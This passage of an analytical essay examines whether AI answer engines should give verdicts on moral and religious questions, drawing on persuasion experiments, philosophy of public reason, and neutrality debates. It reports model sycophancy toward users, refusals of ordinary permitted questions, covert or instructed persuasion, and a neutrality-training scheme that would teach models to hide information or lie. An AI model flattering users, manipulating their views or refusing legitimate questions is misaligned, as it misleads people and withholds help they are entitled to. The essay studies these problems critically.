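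So the engine misleads no more people on average, but it misleads them all at once. In the first society, the 300,000 people who are wrong live among 700,000 who can argue with them. In the second, if the engine is wrong, nobody is left to point it out.

A shared engine could still be worth having if it were much more reliable. With a 5 percent chance of error, it would mislead an average of 50,000 people in a million, and the public might accept a small risk of everyone being wrong together. That risk is acceptable for a question like the melting point of gallium, because somebody would soon notice a mistake. For moral questions, nobody knows the error rate, and dissenters such as the abolitionists have often exposed the errors.

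Real advisers aren't independent either. Priests of the same church give much the same advice, and newspapers copy one another. So the two societies differ less in practice, though a single engine is still the extreme case.

### Models with instructions to persuade

Most experiments on influence have tested models that researchers told to change people's minds. In an early experiment from 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

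Much larger experiments followed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, each instructed to win them over to a particular position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that a model using the best combination of techniques would move people 15.9 points, and 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. For GPT-4o, one of the models, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

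A single 200-word message also moved people by roughly 7 points, so the effect doesn't require a long exchange. This matters because answer engines often reply only once. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, 29.7 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 percent on average.

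Conversations with AI models can also change how people intend to vote, though less easily. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked to a model that advocated either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), this moved support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. The share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked to the pro-Harris model, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after they talked to the pro-Trump model.

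The effects in Canada were larger. The model that argued for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised his share by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. It had this effect even though, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, participants knew that it would try to persuade them. Models may even be better at persuading people than the best human speakers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared them with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

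These studies are good evidence of what a company or government could do if it wanted to change people's minds. They are weaker evidence of what happens when someone asks an engine whether the death penalty is just, because the engine normally hasn't been instructed to persuade them.

### Models with a moral outlook

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to an engine that gives moral verdicts. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one utilitarian and one deontological. The deontological version reasoned from rules, such as a rule against killing, that hold even when breaking them would do more good.

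In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without a model.

Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five might care strongly about the rule against killing or care little about the five. To tell these apart, the researchers used ten dilemmas in which a harmful act would do more good than harm and ten in which it would not. Rejecting the harm in both sets suggests a commitment to rules, while accepting it only when the benefits outweigh it suggests a concern with consequences. The table gives average scores on a scale with a standard deviation of roughly 1.

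| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination towards rules, among people who talked to the deontological model | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Inclination towards consequences, among people who talked to the utilitarian model | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model strengthened participants' inclination towards its principles and left the other inclination largely unchanged. After two weeks, about 72 percent of the shift towards rules and about 81 percent of the shift towards consequences remained. These effects are large, but each participant had about 50 exchanges with a model that argued from a single theory, many more than most people would have with an answer engine. Participants also judged the same dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

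The second experiment tested whether the shift carried over to politics. Lyu and colleagues assigned 274 Americans to discuss the dilemmas with one of the models or to judge them alone. Everyone then read 11 policies that their local government might introduce and rated how much they agreed with each and how likely they were to vote for it. The deontological model made people more inclined towards rules, which in turn lowered their support for almost all the policies. Through this shift, agreement with free choice on abortion fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and support also fell for compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. The researchers had expected this, because people anxious to avoid doing wrong may prefer to leave things as they are. The utilitarian model had no significant effect of this kind on any of the 11 policies.

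The policies were imaginary and nobody voted, so these were not real choices. The figures are also estimates of how much of the change came about through people's moral inclinations. Such estimates are less reliable than a direct comparison between the groups, because something else could explain why people who favour rules dislike new policies.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also found lasting effects in a smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. In half the cases participants discussed with a chatbot, it had hidden instructions to lower ratings above the midpoint of a nine-point scale and raise ratings below it. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average, and low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes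 were still there two weeks later, and participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

The weakness of this design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where unusually high or low ratings tend to move anyway when people rate a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but the result would have been more convincing if the chatbot had pushed some ratings away from the middle.

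### Ordinary answers

Only a few experiments have tested answers from models that nobody had told to take a side. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for it and sometimes against, so the researchers showed each of 767 Americans one of the two answers. Participants tended to follow the answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them.

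A more recent experiment found no such effect. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic they assigned participants at random to one of these conditions:

- no conversation
- three minutes with a model that had instructions to present both sides
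- three minutes with a model that had instructions to argue for one side
- three minutes with a model that had no such instructions, but that had leaned conservative or liberal on the topic in earlier tests.

The last condition is most like an ordinary answer engine. Models in that condition moved people 0.2 percentage points away from the models' own lean, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Telling a model to argue for a side added 10.6 points. Talking to the balanced model moved people no more than having no conversation.

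This is the best evidence that ordinary answers do little, but it has limits. A rough conversion of the published margin of error allows for an effect of about 1.5 points, as in the invented referendum. The models may also have mostly not stated their opinions. Conversations with the uninstructed models ended on the side of the model's lean only half the time, compared with 60 percent when the model was instructed to argue. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a plain verdict would have no effect. Krügel's participants read a definite argument, and it shifted their views. Americans also tend to have firm party loyalties on guns and taxes, and they may be easier to sway on free will or on whether to lie to a dying relative.

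Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion over a longer period. They gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states a chatbot they had designed. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot began to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36. In a hypothetical ballot, these shifts would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

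The covert chatbot had few chances to argue its position on basic income. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40 percent of the group still never saw basic income mentioned. However, people who had more conversations that mentioned it were no more persuaded, so a passing remark may be a weak way to change someone's mind.

Answer engines mostly influence people differently, by answering questions they have chosen to ask. A smaller test in the same project resembles this more closely. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinions by a modest 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

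People don't often ask about the most contested subjects. Abortion came up in 0.04 percent of the conversations on the researchers' platform. Even at that rate, a service with a billion conversations a week would have 400,000 about abortion, and the people who ask may be the ones who haven't made up their minds.

### Are people's views becoming more alike?

An engine could narrow the range of opinion without favouring either side, by giving everyone the same few considerations. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes a study that found a narrower range of knowledge in chatbots' answers than in a basic web search. The range has widened over the past three years, but the most diverse of 27 systems still trailed web search by nearly 19 percent, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026).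 This measures what the systems offer, and people could in principle still draw very different conclusions from it.

Research on writing is mixed on whether language models change what people say or only how they say it. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports that an analysis of more than 880,000 texts found models were making styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. The randomised trials in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that writing with a model can also influence the views people express. Changing what people write does not necessarily change what they believe, though both changed among Jakesch's participants.

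Even a neutral engine might make views more alike. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulated group discussions and found that a model instructed to be neutral moved groups from extreme opinions towards the middle. This would help if a group were talking itself into violence, but it would have hindered the abolitionists. None of these studies measured whether a real public's moral views have converged, so this half of the argument from influence remains mostly a prediction.

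### A company without a mandate

The argument from legitimacy would apply even if an engine were always right. The philosopher David Estlund has argued that knowing what other people should do doesn't by itself give anyone authority over them. A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to take his cigarettes away. Likewise, a company that set out to settle moral questions for the public would need a mandate as well as the right answers. Voters can remove a legislator whose views on abortion they reject, but not the staff who decide how an engine answers questions about it. Users in Kenya or Poland have even less say over a company in California.

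The idea of public reason makes this objection more precise. John Rawls, its best-known defender, thought that people in a free society will always disagree about religion and morality. He concluded that a state should justify its most basic laws with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. It should not ban abortion on the grounds that the soul enters the body at conception, or permit it on the grounds that souls don't exist, because citizens can reasonably reject either claim.

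An engine that followed the same rule could discuss abortion in terms of women's equality, bodily freedom and the protection of life, but it couldn't base a verdict on a claim about souls. It would also never give a verdict on whether God exists.

One reply, as with Hand's objection to the political criterion, is that an engine doesn't compel anyone. Rawls himself left churches, universities and newspapers free to argue from their own convictions. This reply seems right as long as people can easily ignore the engine or choose another, but it weakens if a few engines are built into every phone, search page and school.

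From 1949 to 1987, a US federal rule called the fairness doctrine required private radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and present contrasting views. Its defenders argued that because frequencies were scarce, whoever held one had duties to the public. Regulators abandoned the rule partly because the number of channels had grown. By this reasoning, a private company's freedom to take sides depends on how many real alternatives its audience has.

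A mandate wouldn't solve the whole problem. An elected government that dictated an engine's moral verdicts would have a better mandate than any company, yet many people would find this more alarming than a company doing it. A company could poll its users, but then the majority would settle moral questions for the minority, which public reason was supposed to prevent. Perhaps nobody should have the power to settle a public's moral questions. If so, the argument from legitimacy is a stronger objection to a few organisations giving verdicts to almost everyone than to engines giving verdicts at all.

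### Newspapers, good arguments and competitors

Newspapers, schools and churches also influence what people believe, and few of us want them to stop. But readers of a Catholic weekly know where it stands and can allow for that. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that ChatGPT was worse at persuading people who saw it as politically biased. An engine with a reputation for impartiality might therefore have more influence than a newspaper known to have the same lean. Schools are a closer comparison, since children can't easily leave them, but parents and voters have some control over what schools teach.

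Another reply is that good arguments ought to persuade people. If an engine gives someone a sound reason to stop eating meat and she stops, it would be odd to call that manipulation rather than moral learning. This is a fair objection to treating every change of mind as harm. But Lyu's two models moved people towards rival theories by almost the same amount, 0.83 and 0.84 points. The direction depended on which theory the researchers had given the model, and the quality of the arguments can hardly explain that. Both theories may have good arguments on their side. In that case, people who heard only one set missed the other, and an engine that presented both would let people compare them.

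Competing engines may also restore variety. Users seem to dislike bias when they notice it. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who used the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it as more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed its views too hard could lose customers to a rival.

Variety also requires the rivals to differ, but most of the models Aldahoul and colleagues tested leaned the same way on American policy questions. In the simulation study, the correlation between different models' final responses was 0.3 to 0.4. In the earlier example, with *n* engines of equal size and a correlation of *r* between their errors, the standard deviation of the share of people misled is √(0.3 × 0.7 × (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)). If the engines' errors were as correlated as the responses in the simulation study, *r* would be 0.3 to 0.4.

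| | Standard deviation of the share misled |
|---|---|
| One engine | 46 points |
| Five engines, correlation 0.35 | 32 points |
| Unlimited engines, correlation 0.35 | 27 points |
| Five independent engines | 20 points |
| 1,000 independent advisers | 1.4 points |

Competition between five similar engines would help, but adding more similar ones would help very little. Engines that made their mistakes independently would do much better, but for that, companies would probably have to use different training text and different people to judge the answers.

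Companies might instead compete by giving each user an engine that shares their outlook. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) analyses a similar choice with a mathematical model of writing. In the model, whether writers share an AI system or have personalised ones partly determines whether they converge on one norm or each settle into their own. If moral views followed the same pattern, personalised engines would preserve the disagreements between Catholics and utilitarians, but a Catholic would seldom hear a good utilitarian argument unless she asked for one.

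## What is lost when an engine declines to answer?

A company worried about incompetence, deference and influence could have its engine decline to answer contested moral and metaphysical questions. This would protect the company from the charge of telling the public what to think. But someone who asked whether abortion is wrong would get no answer, though she might have to act on one within days.

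### People who have to decide

Many people consult an engine because they want to know what to do. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's model and kept about 639,000 from different users. In about 38,000 of these, or 6 percent, people were asking what they personally should do. David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, told Sinai and Synapses that his group found a similar share, 5 to 7 percent, in another collection of chats. Most of the requests to Claude were about health, work, relationships or money, but such questions often have a moral side, as when someone asks whether to move a parent with dementia into a care home. Some users said they had turned to Claude because they couldn't find or afford a professional.

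When an engine refuses to discuss a choice that can't be postponed, the user still has to make it. A woman deciding whether to continue a pregnancy, for example, can't suspend judgment for long, because doing nothing is also a choice. The philosopher William James called such choices "forced" and made a similar point about religion in 1896. He argued that a person who waits for proof of God misses the benefits of belief, if God exists, just as surely as someone who denies that God exists.

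Someone may need an answer and still get a poor one from an engine, which usually has only one side of the story. Anthropic gives the example of a model agreeing that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them, based only on the user's account. By the company's own automated measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations about personal guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. This is a good reason for engines to be wary of telling people what to do, but a weaker reason for refusing, since an engine can point out that it has only one side and still help someone think.

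### Withholding a view for the user's own good

A company might say that it withholds answers for its users' benefit, because they would otherwise believe whatever the engine told them. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, defines it as interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to benefit them epistemically, for example by giving them truer beliefs.

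Alvin Goldman started the modern debate in 1991 by questioning the plausible rule that, from a purely epistemic point of view, if you control the evidence someone will use to answer a question, you should give them all the relevant evidence you can easily provide. American judges break this rule when they keep hearsay or a defendant's past crimes from jurors. They expect such evidence to mislead the jury, and Goldman thought this kind of interference could be justified. Pritchard (2013) points out in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* that withholding such evidence isn't mainly for the jurors' sake, since the defendant benefits most from an accurate verdict.

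A company that refuses to discuss abortion because it fears bad publicity is protecting itself, not being paternalistic. If it is trying to protect its users, it needs a justification like the one a judge has for controlling evidence, which is hard to find. A trial has a fixed question, but people's interests change as they learn. Someone who asks whether euthanasia is wrong may discover that she really wants to know how well doctors can control pain. A judge also has a public mandate to control evidence, which a company lacks. Croce notes in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority* that philosophers have paid surprisingly little attention to the question of who may interfere.

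Withholding a fact for someone's own good can unexpectedly keep them from learning something else. In *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, Joshi imagines that Mustard wants Peacock to believe, correctly, that Wadsworth killed Green. He doesn't tell her that Scarlett left the mansion that evening, because he thinks she would read too much into it. Peacock comes to the right belief about the murder. But she knows things about Scarlett's job and debts that Mustard doesn't, and if he had told her about Scarlett leaving, she would have worked out that Scarlett was involved in Wadsworth's insurance fraud. An engine that answers millions of strangers has much less information than Mustard did about how each of them could use a fact it withholds.

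The best reply is that a company can withhold its engine's verdict without withholding anything else. Pritchard argues that true belief isn't the only thing that matters here, and a user who reaches her own conclusion may gain the understanding that Hills values. She also loses little evidence without the verdict if nobody knows how reliable the engine is. Joshi's account allows for this approach, because he holds that experts avoid paternalism if they give a representative summary of the evidence and let people make up their own minds.

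The charge of paternalism is much stronger against an engine that withholds arguments and facts than against one that withholds its opinion. Simpson would rather consult the person than interfere, and an engine can easily do that. It could set out the arguments and ask whether the user wants to know which it finds more convincing.

### How people react to a refusal

People who get no answer may also go somewhere worse. Data & Society's *Data Voids* describes how manipulators exploit search terms for which there is little good material. *Data Void Exploits* gives the example of Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about an American politician, where searches for the relevant keywords turned up disinformation. If mainstream engines refused to discuss whether one race is superior to another, racists might be the people most eager to answer.

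Someone who gets no answer from an engine might ask her sister or read an encyclopaedia instead, and be better off. The effect on public discussion may last longer. People have traditionally used public forums to share advice about getting around unjust or absurd rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) warns that if they take such questions to private chats with models that refuse to help, this shared archive will stop growing. This argument applies less well to most contested questions, because there is already plenty of good writing about subjects such as abortion and God.

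Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how people react when a system sometimes refuses to answer. They showed each of 599 American adults 18 general-knowledge questions, on subjects such as health and law, with prepared replies. One group saw nine correct answers and nine false ones. In the other four groups, two or four of the replies were refusals, either with no explanation or with a brief one, such as that the system had found conflicting information.

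Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers 0.82 points less accurate than the correct ones on a five-point scale. Explaining refusals helped only when refusals were rare. The table shows average satisfaction with the refusals on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Two refusals in 18 replies | Four refusals in 18 replies |
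|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| With an explanation | 1.91 | 1.41 |

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that occasional refusals make an engine seem more discerning and so lead people to trust the answers it does give. Participants rated the answers as equally accurate whether or not the system sometimes refused. Refusals didn't damage the system's overall reputation either, except among people with a strong dislike of uncertainty. These participants preferred the system that never refused, but they were worse at telling its false answers from its correct ones.

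The experiment may not carry over to moral and metaphysical questions, because the researchers deliberately left out polarising topics such as politics and religion. People may see tact in an engine's refusal to say whether God exists, though they see ignorance when it can't answer a question about health. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to what an engine should do, because people preferred a falsehood to an honest refusal. Nahar and colleagues warn that models trained on users' ratings could learn to guess when they don't know. On contested questions, training on ratings might also favour confident verdicts.

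A partial answer seems to bother people much less than a refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated replies to requests that might have been harmful. Giving general information without practical details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. An answer that surveys a moral debate can be more specific than these partial answers, which were deliberately vague.

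### False balance

A survey answer avoids the problems with refusing, but it can mislead people through false balance, a term from journalism. Reporters who gave a climate scientist and a climate sceptic equal time could leave their audience thinking that scientists were evenly split. Similarly, if someone asks an engine whether parents may beat a child for disobedience and it writes one paragraph for each side, she could reasonably conclude that the arguments are about equally good. She could make the same mistake if she asked whether mediums speak to the dead and got the same kind of answer.

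Support for a position is not the same as the strength of its arguments, so weighting a survey by support, the obvious remedy for false balance, does not settle which positions are weak. An engine that weights positions by their arguments has to judge those arguments, which comes close to giving a verdict. Critics of false balance therefore need a way to tell that a position is weak, which is easy enough for the mediums' claims and very hard for positions on free will.

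An engine that doesn't rank the positions can still point out that an argument relies on a false statistic or that its conclusion doesn't follow. The reader will notice if one side's arguments keep failing in these ways, and if neither side's do, she has learned something about why the dispute has lasted.

A response can include arguments from both sides and still emphasise one side. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined how eight models wrote about 28 contested topics, including which arguments they put first and how much they said about each.

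### Silence on settled questions

If someone asks whether slavery was wrong, "I don't take positions on moral questions" is a bad answer, though not strictly a false one. What a refusal implies depends on which other questions the engine answers. An engine that refused every moral question would imply nothing about slavery in particular, just as a judge who never comments on politics reveals nothing by staying silent on a tax bill. But an engine that condemns torture and then declines to condemn slavery implies that slavery is more debatable. Similarly, an engine that flatly denies that ghosts exist but won't discuss God treats God's existence as a more open question, which some atheists would dispute.

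The tone of a refusal can convey a judgment too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models' refusals were direct 90 percent of the time and tended to express disapproval or criticism, whereas people usually soften a refusal with apologies and excuses. A woman who asks whether her abortion was wrong and gets a curt refusal might well take it as a rebuke. Others may suspect a political motive. Before the 2024 American election, Širovnik investigated whether news missing from search engines and chatbots was a sign of political interference.

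The main objection is that somebody has to decide which questions are settled and might decide wrongly, as an engine might have done about slavery in 1850. But refusing to discuss slavery would also have been unsafe, because it would have kept the abolitionists' arguments from the people who most needed to hear them. The US House of Representatives did something similar from 1836 to 1844 when, under its gag rules, it set aside antislavery petitions without debate. The rules took no position on whether slavery was right, but they plainly suited the slaveholders.

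### Leaving religion out

An engine can also favour one side by leaving out arguments for the other while appearing to answer in full. Readers may not notice a missing argument, though they could disagree with one they saw on the page.

Researchers have studied this most directly for religion. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested whether models mention religion when people ask about everyday moral and personal problems. The questions were not themselves about religion, such as "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?" Most came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and some came from religious contributors.

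The researchers then asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect answers to ten questions each to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. From a pool of 343 questions, Wingate and colleagues kept the 150 with the largest mismatch between people's expectations and models' answers, and put these to 27 models. A reply got full credit for any mention of a religion, a practice such as prayer or a leader such as an imam. The average score was 0.084, so about one reply in twelve contained such a mention. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) gives results for three groups of questions.

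| Subject | People expected religion | Models mentioned religion |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

The gap is partly a product of the method. The study kept the questions with the largest mismatch, which guaranteed a large gap, so the score doesn't show how often models leave out religion in general. The survey also asked about conversations "between two ordinary people", and someone who expects a neighbour to mention God may not want a machine to. Some of the scoring looks doubtful too. The paper presents a reply about coping with a year of mistakes as containing no religion, though the reply suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". The Wild Hunt's *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* adds that nobody has shown that mentioning religion would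 improve the advice.

Even so, the omission can matter. Apart from the spiritual advisor, that reply treats mistakes as something to sort into lists and learn from. A Catholic might think first of confession, and a Jew or a Muslim of repentance. An engine that never mentions these possibilities in effect treats guilt as a psychological problem, without telling the user that this is one view among several. The people affected may also be especially likely to ask. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) surveyed 695 Americans and found that the more religious ones were more open to moral advice from AI, mainly because they were readier to seek moral guidance from many sources. They may well hear the religious view from one of those other sources.

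Any answer leaves out almost everything, so not every omission amounts to taking a position. Leaving the Stoics out of advice about heartbreak isn't a rejection of Stoicism. An omission is more like taking a position when many users would consider the missing view central to the question, and when engines leave it out repeatedly.

An answer shouldn't include a view just because it is popular, though. When Wingate and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 how old the universe is, it replied that it is about 13.8 billion years old and listed the evidence. They count this as an omission because the reply mentions neither creation stories nor young-Earth creationists. But presenting young-Earth creationism as a rival estimate would be false balance. The case for including religious views is much stronger in an answer about guilt, where there is no measurement for them to contradict.

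A companion study, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), looked at the advice 20 models gave about changing religion. The researchers wrote to each model as someone who had belonged to one group all their life and now felt drawn to another, and asked for its thoughts. The 14 groups, which included atheists and agnostics, gave 182 possible conversions (14 × 13). Another model rated each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28 replies. Brown (2026), in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, reported on both studies for the Canadian magazine Broadview.

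None of the 20 models consistently encouraged converts or consistently urged caution. On average, they were more supportive of people joining Catholicism, Sikhism or the Bahá'í faith than of people leaving them, and the reverse was true of Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. But the models differed on some faiths, with some favouring Buddhism and others disfavouring it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user who was drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses about their failed prophecies. Llama 4 Maverick suggested that a Catholic drawn to agnosticism explore their doubts through prayer and scripture. Both replies pushed the user towards one choice without saying whether God exists.

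Israelsen and colleagues don't claim all such differences are bias. Some religions don't accept converts, and leaving some has serious consequences, so treating every conversion identically could be another kind of false balance. Warning someone about real consequences seems fair. Recommending prayer to someone who is losing their faith is harder to defend, because it assumes their doubts are a problem to solve through faith.

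One response is to build separate chatbots for each religion, such as hyder.ai, which draws on Shia Muslim sources. But as the sociologist Christopher Helland suggested to Brown, whoever trains such a system shapes how its users understand the faith. Wingate and colleagues propose a simpler approach, in which an engine could ask whether the user would like a religious perspective. This would consult the user, as Simpson recommends, without assuming that she has any religious beliefs.

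### Engaging without giving a verdict

Users don't seem to demand verdicts on contested questions. In research by Andrew Hall and others, described by Stanford GSB, people found a model's replies less biased and of higher quality when the researchers told it to be neutral. One such reply, about the death penalty, gave strong arguments on both sides and noted the lack of consensus. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), liberals and conservatives both approved of balanced replies, while slanted ones did best with the side they favoured. These were political questions, however, and someone facing a painful personal decision may want more than balance.

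The medical facts and the best arguments on each side could help the woman deciding about her pregnancy. A conditional answer could also show her what follows from her own beliefs about when a person begins to exist. A refusal gives her none of this, so the case for engaging with her question is strong, though the case for adding a verdict is weaker. A verdict would help her if the engine were a better judge than she is, but nobody can show that it is. It might also help if it reflected something she had missed, but the engine could tell her about that without giving a verdict.

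Slavery is different, because an engine that only set out the arguments would omit the most important thing about them, that one side has no case. For questions that are still open, someone would have to show that people with a good account of the arguments gain something more from hearing the engine's opinion. None of these experiments tested that. Researchers could give people facing a real decision either a survey of the arguments or the same survey with a verdict added. They could then see which group understood the issue better or had fewer regrets a year later, but not which group had decided rightly.

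## What would a neutral answer be?

A company that lets its engine discuss abortion without giving a verdict will probably call the answer neutral. People use "neutral" in at least five senses, and an answer that is neutral in one sense can be partisan in another.

### Five kinds of neutrality

Three meanings of neutrality come from a debate about how states should treat their citizens. According to *Liberal neutrality on the good*, supporters of state neutrality want to extend religious tolerance to every dispute about how to live. Gaus, in *Liberal Neutrality*, remarks that most political philosophers seem to know whether they are for or against neutrality, though there is considerable confusion about what it is. Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* also calls the idea ambiguous, since some people want the state to be neutral between views, others want it to have neutral aims, and a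 few want its policies to have neutral effects.

A policy has a neutral aim if nobody adopted it to promote one view of how to live. It has a neutral effect if it helps no view more than the others, and a neutral justification if the reasons for it don't assume that one view is better. A policy can be neutral in one of these ways but not in another. A law that closes shops on Sundays so that workers share a day off may have a neutral aim and justification, but it is harder on Jewish shopkeepers who already close on Saturdays. A government that repairs cathedrals because tourists like them is deliberately helping one religion, for a reason an atheist could accept.

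The other two kinds come from journalism and reference works. Equal treatment means giving each side the same space and care. Due weight, Wikipedia's term, means giving each view space in proportion to its support. The table shows what each of the five kinds would require of an answer engine.

| Kind of neutrality | Requirement | Reply to "Is abortion wrong?" |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Nobody designed the reply to promote a side | Could be lopsided, or even a verdict, if nobody intended it |
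| Effect | The reply moves opinion no further one way than the other | Whatever mix of arguments leaves the balance of opinion unchanged |
| Justification | The company can defend the reply without assuming that abortion is or isn't wrong | Probably a survey, on the grounds that users should decide for themselves |
| Equal treatment | Each side gets the same space and care | One paragraph for each side |
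| Due weight | Each view gets space in proportion to its support | About six sentences to one for permissibility if academic philosophers are the reference group, and nearly equal space if the American public is |

Neutrality of effect would make an answer engine worse, though it appeals to people worried about influence. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) explains that a developer could achieve it by measuring how conversations shift people's voting intentions and training the model until the shift disappeared. Such a model would learn to stop people from changing their minds, if necessary by hiding information or lying, because the training would penalise good reasons for doing so as much as bad ones. If a fact about fetal development tended to move readers in one direction, the engine would have to leave it out or cancel its effect.

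Neutrality of justification is more promising, but the justification may not itself be neutral. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* discusses Charles Larmore's reading of John Stuart Mill, on which Mill's principles are neutral between ways of life but his defence of them relies on the disputed value of individuality. A company that surveys the abortion debate so that users can decide for themselves faces the same problem. Someone who thinks people should accept the Church's guidance on grave moral matters could reject that justification, even if the survey described the Church's position perfectly.

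### Due weight and its critics

Wikipedia has tried to write neutrally about contested subjects since 2001. Under an early version of its neutral point of view policy, editors were to present ideas so that "both supporters and opponents can agree", with the caveat that some ideologues would accept only a forceful statement of their own view. Under the present policy, editors should give a fair and proportionate account of all the significant views that reliable sources have published. Proportionate coverage avoids false balance, so an article on the Earth need not give half its space to the view that it is flat.

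Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, thinks its new policy has abandoned neutrality. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he quotes his January 2002 draft, under which an article must not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". He objects that well-informed people disagree about which views are significant and which sources are reliable, so an encyclopedia that settles those questions first has already taken sides. His main religious example is the article "Yahweh", which describes the God of the Hebrew Bible as an ancient deity of weather and war who headed a pantheon. Sanger says this is the view of secular scholars, and that the article ignores religious scholars who know the texts just as well.

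The objection is serious for answer engines because the weights depend heavily on whom one counts, as the survey of philosophers showed for the existence of God. But Sanger's alternative needs a cutoff too, for which views to include. He concedes that no encyclopedia can represent every view, since there are many cranks in the world, and he doesn't say how to recognise them. He also lists the article on climate change denial among his examples of extreme bias, so his cutoff might let in views that conflict with the evidence.

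Sanger's most useful point is that neutrality is relative to a scope, meaning a range of views. A text can be neutral between Christian views of God but not between Christian and Hindu ones. An article on gun control in an encyclopedia of American politics can take a right to own guns for granted, because the Constitution grants one, but the same article would look strange in a British encyclopedia. An answer engine that serves everyone has no stated subject or country to narrow its scope.

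*A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026) presented a short text for Wikipedias in all languages, under which neutrality would be non-negotiable and editors could not override it by consensus. One editor replied that editors usually settle such matters by something close to a vote, so the same rule will naturally lead to different results on different Wikipedias.

### Approximating neutrality

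Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that full neutrality is out of reach for several reasons:

- The ideal of neutrality already favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility.
- The middle of the political spectrum is a position like any other.
- Staying silent tends to help whichever side is stronger.
- Nobody can fully predict a reply's consequences or verify its makers' intentions.
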